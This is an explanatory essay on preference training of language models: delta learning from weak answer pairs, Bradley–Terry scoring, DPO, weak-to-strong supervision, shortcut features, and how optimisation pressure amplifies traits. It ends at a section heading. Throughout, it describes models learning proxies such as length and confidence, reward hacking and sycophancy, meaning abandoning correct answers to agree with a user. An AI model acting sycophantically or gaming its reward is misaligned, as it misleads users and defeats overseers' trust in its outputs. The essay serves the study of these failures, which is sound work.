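# Which directions a model extrapolates when it surpasses its preference data

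## How a model can be trained on comparisons it surpasses

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons. A person or a program marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward answers like the better one and away from answers like the worse. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and a round of imitation, in which it learns to answer questions from worked examples. Developers like comparisons partly because they are easy to collect, since most people can say which of two summaries they prefer more readily than they can write a good one. A model can improve even when all the answers in the pairs are worse than its own, or when the judge is less able than it is. But two answers seldom differ in quality alone, and the model may extend any of their differences beyond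 what the pairs show.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on pairs of answers that two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, gave to the same prompts. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, the 3B model scores slightly below the student and the 1B model far below it. The judge in a comparison can be a person, a model or a rule. Here the rule was to always choose the larger model's answer, so nobody read the answers to decide which was better.

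Imitating the 3B model would be a poor way to improve such a student. Supervised finetuning (SFT), the standard method of imitation, trains a model to give a higher probability to each successive word of an example answer. If it worked perfectly, the student's answers would be indistinguishable from the examples. A student that gets eight problems in ten right would then drop to six if the example answers are right on six.

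A comparison shows which of two answers is better without making either one a target to imitate. Suppose a teacher hands back two mediocre essays and marks one higher because it cites its evidence. A writer better than either author can still learn from this to cite evidence. Geng and colleagues call the quality difference between the two answers the delta. They hypothesize that training on a pair can carry a student beyond the chosen answer's quality even when that answer is no better than what the student can already do, so that imitating it hurts or at best does nothing. They claim only that natural pairs of this kind exist. Their experiments, in which weak pairs improve a stronger student, support that claim, but they don't show that a quality difference by itself guarantees a gain.

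Developers of full-scale models have taken up the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, reports that further imitation of another model, Qwen3 32B, had stopped helping. The developers kept the Qwen3 32B answers, paired each with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and trained on the contrast. Qwen3 32B is a strong model, so imitating its answers can stop helping even when they are no worse than those of the model being trained.

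### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To turn a pile of pairs into a training signal, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score and that the judge's choice is a noisy reading of the two scores. The most common version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

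P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the judge picks A about 73 times in 100. If A scores 3 instead, the probability rises to 0.88, and if the scores are equal, it is 0.5. If A scores 12 and B scores 11, the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two poor answers can therefore give the same information about a score difference as two excellent ones. But comparisons among poor answers cannot be used to determine how good either answer is, or whether more of the trait that separated them is still worth having at the student's level.

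To build a reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns a single number, and train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 0.13 when it leads by two. Because the loss never reaches zero, if the labels always favour some trait, making the score rise more steeply with that trait always lowers the loss a little more. The finished reward model can also score answers that nobody compared, and its scores for answers better, longer or odder than any in the data are extrapolations.

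### Moving the student, and holding it back

In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving away from the starting model acts as a brake. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(student, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have drifted. It is the average, over the student's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the student may lose its variety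 and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Most implementations still included the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Developers commonly drop it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, and the developers of *Olmo 3* did so.

In the exact solution to this trade-off, the ideal student gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, an extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. So β governs much of what researchers call optimisation pressure, which is how far training pushes the student toward high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour. The ideal student only shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already have given, however rarely.

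Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They turned the solution around. If the ideal student's probabilities depend on the scores, one can read the scores off the probabilities: an answer's score is β times the logarithm of its probability under the student divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. Writing π for the student's probability, π₀ for the starting model's and σ for the logistic function, the loss for one pair is

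−log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the implied scores still rank in the wrong order. The two effects roughly cancel for faults that both answers share, so training on a pair of weak answers need not pull the model down to their level.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during DPO, with the rejected answer's falling faster. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly of a kind absent from the data. The pair contains no information about what those answers are like, and Lambert says the practical effect is poorly understood.

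### Better than the answers, better than the judge

People may mean any of three things when they say a model surpasses its preference data, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The student may already be better than the answers being compared, as Tülu was with the Llama pairs. The judge can still be excellent, since a mathematician can rank two bad proofs correctly. But a correctly labelled difference may not help a stronger student, because the better of two bad proofs avoids a blunder that the student never makes. Training runs on deliberately weak answers test this directly, and mathematical analysis of weak teachers gives conditions under which the difference between them points toward the goal.

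The student may also be better than the judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this case by training a large model on labels from a small one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The answers being compared may be very good, and may even be the student's own, but the labels are weak. Burns and colleagues thought the student might learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, or the labels might merely draw out what the student already knows about the task. Much depends on the kind of error. A judge who makes random mistakes adds noise, which a large dataset can average out, whereas a judge who is always swayed by the confident answer pushes the labels in a consistent direction. Experiments with weak supervisors are relevant to this case, as are audits that search preference data and reward models for consistent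 leanings.

The remaining possibility is that the student ends up better than both the answers and the judge. Showing this requires a measure independent of both, such as a game score or an answer key, and a comparison with the student's own starting level. Tülu, for example, started above both Llamas on grade-school mathematics, so it would have finished above them even if training had changed nothing. Games and simulated tasks with a known score provide the clearest evidence. Training runs on conversational models show what happens in practice, but the quality of a conversation has no answer key, and the grader may share the judge's preferences.

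### One pair, several directions

Suppose a prompt asks what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mount Everest. The true figure is a little over 70 °C. The rejected answer is "Probably around 90 °C, I think." The chosen answer is "Water boils at exactly 80 °C on the summit, because the air pressure there is only a third of its value at sea level." The chosen answer is more accurate, though still wrong. It is also four times as long, and it uses "exactly" where the rejected answer uses "probably". Before training, the student would have written "About 72 °C, though it varies a little with the weather", which is better than both.

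After training on many pairs like this one, the student could do any of the following, or some mixture of them:

- become more accurate, by taking more care over figures here and on other questions
- become longer, by keeping its 72 °C and adding three paragraphs on air pressure and mountain cookery
- become surer, by dropping "about" and the remark on the weather, which does little harm here but turns an honest guess into a false assertion wherever the student does not know
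- stay put, because the penalty is strong, or because training mostly suppresses answers that it would hardly ever have given

The student's starting position relative to the two answers differs by trait. On accuracy it is already past the chosen answer, so any gain is extrapolation. On length and confidence it sits between the two answers, so it can move some way toward the chosen one by imitation. The student could also extrapolate in an unhelpful direction. The chosen answer names a lower temperature than the rejected one, and a student that learned to name lower temperatures would soon name one below the true value.

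Intended quality, or true reward, is what the trainers want more of, whether or not the labels measure it. If the trainers of this student want accuracy, then length and confidence are proxies, which are traits that correlate with intended quality in the data but are distinct from it. Agreement with the user is another common proxy, and agreeing when the user is wrong is called sycophancy. Which traits count as proxies depends on the trainers' aims. A trainer who wants an explanation along with the figure wants some of the extra length for its own sake.

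In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formally define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward across the behaviour of a starting model. That correlation can break down once training optimises the proxy. In their traffic-control example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers, so average speed seems a sensible reward, but the link may not hold once a controller does everything it can to raise average speed. By this definition, the whole output of a reward model is a proxy, and length or confidence is a trait through which that output can diverge from what the trainers want.

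*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, which applies to the labels alone. It separates features the trainers want the student to prefer, such as correctness and safety, from features to which the student should stay indifferent, such as formatting and length. The test requires that no feature in the second group predict the judge's choice better than a coin toss. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, 40 have a bulleted list only in the chosen answer, 10 have one only in the rejected answer, and 50 have one in both or neither. Someone who always picks the answer with the list, and tosses a coin for the other 50 pairs, will match the judge 65 times on average. The Everest pair, taken alone, fails this test for length and confidence, as any single pair must for any such trait on which its answers differ. To separate accuracy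 from length and confidence, the data must include pairs in which the short or hesitant answer is the accurate one.

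## Theory of when the difference between two weak answers points toward the goal

Without such pairs, several scoring rules fit the data equally well. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its quality and its length, and every chosen answer is one point better and one point longer than the rejected one. The chosen answer then leads by the sum of the two weights, however that sum is divided between them. A rule that rewards only quality and a rule that rewards only length, with the same total weight, give every label the same probability, so they have the same loss no matter how many pairs of this kind are added.

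| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Lead of the chosen answer in the data | Lead of an answer one point better and one point shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The rules differ only on comparisons that are not in the data. A student that surpasses its data writes kinds of answers that nobody compared, so its behaviour depends on which rule it has learned.

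Ambiguity can also arise with a single trait. If all the answers run from 50 to 200 words and the longer one always wins, the labels fit two rules equally well: every extra word helps, or extra words stop helping at 300. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a feeding robot whose recorded movements nearly all approached the patient's mouth from the front. A reward for moving the spoon ever further in that direction therefore fit almost as well as a reward for bringing it close to the mouth.

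Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the problem in general form in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable when other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much is collected. The ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use. By this standard, any of the four rules in the table would be adequate for ranking more answers like those in the data, but not for training a student whose answers will move beyond them.

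Suppose the judge sees everything that matters, chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula and compares every possible pair. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) recounts a result from Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities then determine the total reward of each course of action up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. The problem with quality and length arises because some pairs are missing.

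Knowing how often an answer wins is more informative than knowing only which answer wins. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different student models, because training with a drift penalty depends on the size of the score gaps. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the drift penalty.

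### A student, two teachers and a true direction

No real dataset covers every pair, so Geng and colleagues ask when an incomplete and partly wrong set of comparisons still moves a student model in the right direction. They answer this for a model simple enough to solve.

The theory uses linear classifiers in place of language models. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A classifier is a list of d weights, and it labels an input 1 if the weighted sum of the numbers is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The weights can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and the correct labels come from one particular arrow, the true direction. Because the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, a classifier's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the true direction, divided by 180 degrees. An arrow at right angles to the true direction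 therefore gives the correct label half the time.

The cosine of that angle measures skill. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Let a0 be the cosine for the student, ac for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and ar for the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. The chosen teacher must be better than the rejected one (ac > ar), but both may be worse than the student. Some pairs will be reversed, because the weaker teacher is occasionally right where the stronger one is wrong.

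Training makes the chosen teacher's label more probable and the rejected teacher's label less probable. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Where the teachers agree on a label, the two pushes cancel exactly and the student does not move. Only disagreements count.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the push is proportional to the chosen teacher's arrow minus the rejected teacher's arrow, with both scaled to length one. Call this difference v. It does not depend on the student.
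3. Training therefore moves the student along a straight line in the direction of v.
4. The part of v that lies along the true direction has length ac − ar, which is positive even if both teachers are poor. The rest of v is at right angles to the true direction and contains everything else in which the teachers differ.
5. The first steps along the line turn the student toward the true direction exactly when

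(ac − ar)(1 − a0²) − a0 × overlap > 0

The overlap is the dot product of two error vectors. The first is the part of the student's unit-length vector that is perpendicular to the true direction, and the second is the part of v that is perpendicular to the true direction. The overlap is large when the teachers' difference pushes the student further into mistakes it already makes.

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves, because pushing a vector forward hardly turns it when it already points nearly the right way. Geng and colleagues also prove that, with enough dimensions, large enough batches and a small enough learning rate, training on random batches stays close enough to the ideal line to preserve the gain with high probability. The guaranteed gain in the student's cosine is of the order of the square of the left-hand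 side.

### How much unwanted difference a student can tolerate

For example, a student with a0 = 0.8 is right about 80 per cent of the time, and teachers with ac = 0.5 and ar = 0.3 are right about 67 and 60 per cent of the time. The useful term is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072.

The part of the student's arrow perpendicular to the true direction has length √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. Let e be the component of v along this part, which measures how much further the chosen teacher leans toward the student's error than the rejected teacher does. The overlap is then 0.6e, and the condition becomes 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.6 × e > 0, or e < 0.15. If e exceeds 0.15, training makes the student worse from the first step, even though the better teacher supplies the chosen labels.

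For any student that does better than chance, the limit is

e < (ac − ar) × √(1 − a0²) / a0

This follows from the theorem's condition, but Geng and colleagues did not publish it as a result. With the same two teachers, a student at a0 = 0.99 can tolerate an e of only about 0.028. A student that is further ahead can tolerate less bias shared with the chosen teacher.

Geng and colleagues expect large values of e to be rare because errors can point in many directions when there are many dimensions. In two dimensions, only one line lies at right angles to the true direction, so the errors of any two classifiers either reinforce or oppose each other. In d dimensions, there are d − 1 independent directions at right angles to the true one. If a teacher's errors are random, they spread over all of these, and the typical share in any single direction is proportional to 1/√(d − 1). For the two teachers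 in the example, the standard deviation of e is about 0.13 in 100 dimensions and 0.029 in 2,000.

| Student's cosine a0 | Student's accuracy | Limit on e | Random teacher pairs over the limit, d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.35 | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.15 | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.066 | about 1 in 90 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.028 | about 1 in 6 |

The published guarantee is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Geng and colleagues show that at least 90 per cent of random teacher pairs will help a student that is 80 per cent accurate, if the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate and there are more than 2,000 dimensions. For a language model, the relevant number is how many independent ways its answers can go wrong, not how many billions of weights it has, and nobody has measured that number.

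### Why training has to stop in time

Even when the condition holds, it applies only to small steps along v. Suppose e is zero and the two teachers' errors are at right angles to each other. For every 0.2 that v moves the student along the true direction, it adds about 1.29 of error in directions where the student had none. This error does almost no harm at first, because small sideways steps barely turn the student's vector. But the harm grows with the square of the distance, while the gain grows only in proportion to it.

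The table shows the example student's progress along the line. The middle column is for teachers with independent errors. The last column is for teachers of the same skill whose errors all point the same way, in a direction where the student has no error. Distances are in multiples of v, and the student's arrow has length one.

| Distance along v | Accuracy, independent teacher errors | Accuracy, teachers with the same errors |
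|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 0.05 | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| 0.11 | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| 12 | 56.5% | 88.5% |
| no limit | 54.9% | 86.8% |

These figures also follow from the geometry and are not published results. With independent errors, the student gains at most a tenth of a percentage point. Its accuracy is back to where it started by a distance of 0.11, and if training never stops, it ends up worse than either teacher. The proof assumes that training stops well before the peak, at a distance of about 0.011 in this example. The loss that Geng and colleagues analyse never flattens out, whereas DPO's loss pushes less hard on pairs that the student already ranks correctly.

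The theorem explains why the difference between two weak answers can point toward the goal, but a student would learn very little from random teachers. Teachers that make the same mistakes are far more useful, because subtracting one from the other removes the shared mistakes and leaves mostly their difference in skill. This may partly explain why pairs from two sizes of the same model family have worked in practice, though the theorem cannot confirm it.

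### When the errors are shared

The guarantee for random teachers depends on their errors being unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from overlapping text, often with preference data from the same few sources, so they probably share faults. The effect depends on which models share a fault and how strongly.

Suppose the student's only error is a lean toward long answers. If both teachers lean toward length by 0.4, the leans cancel and e is zero. If the chosen teacher leans by 0.4 and the rejected one by 0.2, e is 0.2, which is over the limit of 0.15, so training hurts. If the rejected teacher has the stronger lean, e is negative, and training also corrects the student's lean. For the student at 0.99, even leans of 0.43 and 0.40 would be too far apart.

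A student with no bias toward longer answers can acquire one. The condition concerns overall accuracy. If e is small enough, the student will become more accurate at first, but it will also pick up whatever new behaviors differ between the teachers.

In the theorem, the labels depend only on which teacher gave the answer, with no separate judge. A judge who favours length would make the chosen answers longer than the rejected ones on average, even if a single model wrote them all, and so would reintroduce a difference that had cancelled. If the judge and the student got their bias from the same data, the judge adds this difference in the direction of the student's own error, where it does the most damage.

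Language models have a close counterpart to the arrow v. Say that one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one. Given two unmarked answers, A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are the odds that the first model wrote A and the second wrote B, against the reverse. Working this out gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score equal to

log( probability under the chosen model / probability under the rejected model )

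*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies this log-ratio as the reward that best explains such labels. The log-ratio reflects quality only as one of the things that make some answers more likely under one model than under the other.

Suppose that the chosen and rejected models' answers to some prompt differ only in how often they are correct, which is 60 per cent of the time for the chosen model and 40 per cent for the rejected one. With β at 1, the ideal student multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A student that was correct 80 per cent of the time would then be correct 90 per cent of the time, compared with the chosen model's 60 per cent. But if the two models differed instead only in how often they opened with a compliment, again at 60 and 40 per cent, a student that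 did so 80 per cent of the time would also rise to 90 per cent.

Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern with sycophancy, which they measured as how often a model that had correctly answered a factual question switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. They trained 15 students using nine teacher models from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates of each student's two teachers accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. In one run, Qwen3 32B supplied the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B, which switched far less often, supplied the rejected ones. The student's rate rose from about 12 to 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6 per cent. The swap shows that the direction comes from the contrast and not from the prompts, but it does not isolate sycophancy as the cause because it also reverses every other difference between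 the two Qwen models.

More data does not remove a difference of this sort. Curci and colleagues prove that if one fixed pair of models supplies all the answers, independently of each other, the accuracy of guessing the label from a single trait is

1/2 + 1/2 × |share of chosen answers with the trait − share of rejected answers with it|

Suppose the larger model uses bulleted lists in 60 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent. A student that picks the answer with a list, and guesses when both or neither has one, will pick the larger model's answer 65 per cent of the time, however many pairs there are. The student can also learn such shortcuts when the models use lists equally often overall. If the larger model uses more lists than the smaller one when giving advice and fewer in mathematics, the two gaps may cancel across the dataset, but the student can recognise the kind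 of prompt and learn a separate shortcut for each.

The shortcut weakens when the answers come from many models and the labels depend only on quality, because the model that tends to write lists then sometimes writes the losing answer. Curci and colleagues show that the shortcut disappears on average if the trait is unrelated to quality across the whole pool. It remains if, for example, stronger models generally write longer answers.

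Whether the larger model writes longer answers depends on which models are paired. In the data of Curci and colleagues, Qwen3 4B gave a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82 per cent of pairs, while OLMo 2 7B gave a longer answer than OLMo 2 1B in 48 per cent. In the Llama pairs of Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers averaged 779 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 1,041, perhaps because the 1B model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Choosing the larger model's answer can therefore push a student toward longer answers, toward shorter ones or in neither direction.

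The theorem does not need every label to be right, and labels based on model size are often wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares such labels with known answers for seven pairs of models. At most 24 per cent of the answer pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer. Among these, the larger model was correct 84 to 89 per cent of the time on search tasks, but only about 66 per cent of the time on reasoning tasks. In the same paper, preferring a 7B search model to its 3B sibling did not improve a stronger student. A shared bias could explain this result, but so could several other things, and the cause is not known. By contrast, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that pairs from two weak reasoning models improved a student about as much as pairs from a much stronger model.

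### Which of the fitting rules a network learns

When quality and length fit the labels equally well, the outcome depends on the network and how it learns. Most of the evidence comes from research on shortcut features, traits that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere. A standard example is an image classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. To vary the two separately, they mixed two hidden features into artificial inputs of 100 numbers each. The core feature gave the right label 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut feature was no more reliable but took up a larger share of the input. They then compared each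 network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically ideal classifier.

When the features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less reliable. Adding layers made this bias worse, and linear models showed very little of it.

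Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate formula for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common kind of artificial neuron). By this formula, the network is most sensitive to the feature with the largest product of scale and separation. Separation is the number of standard deviations between each class's mean and the midpoint of the two means. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a separation of 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its scale is more than about 24 per cent larger.

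Length, headings and confident wording are probably much more available to a language model than correctness is, because they are visible on the surface of an answer, while checking a proof requires following it. The theorem of Geng and colleagues uses a linear classifier as the student, and Hermann and colleagues found almost no availability bias in models of that kind. The theorem may therefore leave out one of the main reasons a real network would extrapolate length instead of quality.

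Linear models can still favour a shortcut, however, if it holds in most of the training examples. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that fall into clusters, with large clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label and small ones where it does not. They break the network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. The network learns the components that match the large clusters first, and these can keep more influence after training, by an amount that depends on how widely the examples scatter within their clusters. Suppose the shortcut holds in 95 per cent of examples and the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin. Their formula then gives a large cluster about ten times the influence of a small one if the variance within clusters is 0.5, but only 1.4 times if it is 0.01. In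 tests on real images, the shortcut features were less predictive than the core features but more available.

The order in which a network learns features complicates the advice to stop early. In the theorem, a short run protects the student because the teachers' errors build up over time. But if a network learns available features first, a short run may capture the length difference and end before the quality difference has had much effect. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives theoretical grounds for expecting a similar bias toward simple features in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper treats an example whose loss falls early in training as one that the model can predict from an easy feature, such as a stylistic cue or a memorised phrase. Its proposed remedy is to show the model the harder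 examples more often.

The amount of data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes, and only the second number grows with the number of examples. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than a shortcut but needs a quarter of a bit less correction per example. The complex rule gives the shorter description when there are more than 4,000 examples, and the shortcut does when there are fewer. In preference data, the complex rule needs less correction only on pairs where quality and the shortcut favor different answers. If there are no such pairs, the shortcut gives the shorter description however large the dataset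 is.

More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues predict that, with enough examples, a learner will move from the robust rule to a more complex and more predictive one that depends on peculiarities of the training data. They tested this theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks added, and the networks switched between features in the predicted order. Nobody has run the same test on preference pairs. But when a dataset always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, the most predictive feature is which model wrote the answer. If the theory carries over, a model trained on a very large dataset of this kind would learn to recognise the larger model's writing, including its faults, rather than good answers.

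## Theory of how optimisation amplifies traits that go with reward

Once a reward model has learned some rule, good or bad, it scores the answers the student writes, and those scores determine which traits grow. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this stage for one trait, agreement with a user's false belief. They first take the scores as given and ask how the share of agreeing answers changes as optimisation pressure rises. Most of the mathematics applies to any measurable trait of an answer.

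### The covariance rule

The analysis starts from the exact solution for the ideal student. Let k be the pressure, equal to 1/β. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the pressure itself.) Then

ideal probability = starting probability × exp(k × score) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(k × score) over the starting model's answers to the prompt.

Now give each answer a number for the trait, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. The ideal student's average for the trait is the starting model's average of trait × exp(k × score), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average gives the theorem:

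change in the trait = Cov(trait, exp(k × score)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, with averages taken over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward. Even if the reward model does not respond to the trait itself, the trait will grow if it accompanies something the reward model scores highly.

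For a trait that is either present or absent, the change becomes

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the share of starting answers with the trait, M₁ is the average of exp(k × score) among those answers and M₀ is the same average among the rest.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, and training multiplies them by exp(0.2k), where k = 1/β is the pressure. At a pressure of 5 (β = 0.2), the factor is 2.7 and the share of agreeing answers rises to about 54 per cent. At a pressure of 20 (β = 0.05), the factor is 55 and the share rises to about 96 per cent.

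### Why a check at light pressure can mislead

At light pressure, exp(k × score) is close to 1 + k × score, so the change is roughly k × p × (1 − p) times the gap between the average score of agreeing answers and the average score of corrections. In the example, this approximation predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points at a pressure of 1, and the exact figure is 4.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the trait covaries positively with the score itself, the trait must grow over some range of low pressures, but their theorem does not give the width of that range.

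As pressure rises, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and the average is a poor guide to those scores. Suppose that corrections always score 0.5, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 2 once in ten. Agreeing answers then average 0.2, so corrections have the higher mean. The comparison below starts both examples at 30 per cent agreement.

| Pressure k | Agreement when it always scores 0.2 higher | Agreement when it usually scores 0 and occasionally 2 |
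|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 28.1% |
| 1 | 34% | 29.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% |
| 5 | 54% | 99% |
| 20 | 96% | nearly 100% |

The right-hand column shows slightly less agreement at a pressure of 1 than before training, so a developer who checked at that point might conclude that the reward was safe. At a pressure of 2, however, agreeing answers that score 2 make up 43 per cent of all answers, up from 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which agreement rises under light pressure and falls under heavy pressure because agreement earns a steady moderate score while a few corrections earn a very high one.

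Their proofs also suggest a better check, which is to measure the score gap again on the current student's answers. At any pressure, a trait grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the score among those answers. At a pressure of 1, the student's agreeing answers already average 0.90, against 0.5 for corrections, because the student no longer gives most of the low-scoring agreeing answers. A developer who measured the gap at this point could predict the rise.

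Repeated light training can also add up to heavy pressure. Developers sometimes restart training with the latest student as the new starting model, which resets the drift penalty to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for the ideal student, k rounds at a given β have the same effect as one round at β/k. Two rounds at a pressure of 1 would therefore take the student in the right-hand column from 30 per cent to 29.9 per cent after the first round and 50 per cent after the second. In the paper's experiments, the two procedures reached matching reward-model scores, but the resets produced a much higher true reward, so real training does not follow the ideal formula in every respect.

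With no drift penalty, the ideal student gives only the highest-scoring answer, a limit that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as preference collapse. A trait then survives only if that answer has it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that even with a penalty, a student can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the starting model if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. Shapira and colleagues assume that Z is finite, which excludes the heavy-tailed case.

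### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply pressure without training, by sampling N answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N method the theorem is

change in the trait = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. An answer survives if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which is why the power N − 1 appears.

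Best-of-N selection depends only on how the answers rank. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the selected answer agrees unless all N samples are corrections. With 30 per cent agreement at the start, best-of-4 gives 76 per cent, whether agreeing answers lead by 0.2 or 0.002. In the example where agreement occasionally scores 2, best-of-4 cuts agreement from 30 to 12 per cent, but the rate is about 31 per cent with best-of-12 and 86 per cent with best-of-64. Someone who tested only a small N could therefore conclude that best-of-N reduces agreement, when a larger N would increase it.

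### What a trait grows from

The factor p × (1 − p) makes the outcome depend on the starting model as well as the reward. It is largest when half the answers have the trait and approaches zero when almost none or almost all of them do. A starting model that knows the facts and almost never accepts a false belief produces very few agreeing answers for optimisation to amplify. If it never accepts one, reweighting its answers cannot produce agreement.

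If agreement starts at 0.1 per cent of answers and has a steady reward lead of 0.2, its share reaches only 0.27 per cent at a pressure of 5 and 5 per cent at 20. Shapira and colleagues write that near-certainty in the starting model effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds at moderate pressure, but by the same formula, agreement reaches half of all answers at a pressure of about 35.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) illustrates the dependence with a simulated model that chooses among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, not on the trait. The trait still rose when it was more common among high-quality answers and fell when it was more common among poor ones. It could not change when no answer had it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*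 (2023) similarly warned that if a starting model sounds confident mainly when it is correct, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher and training will reinforce confidence.

### How a judge's lean becomes a reward gap

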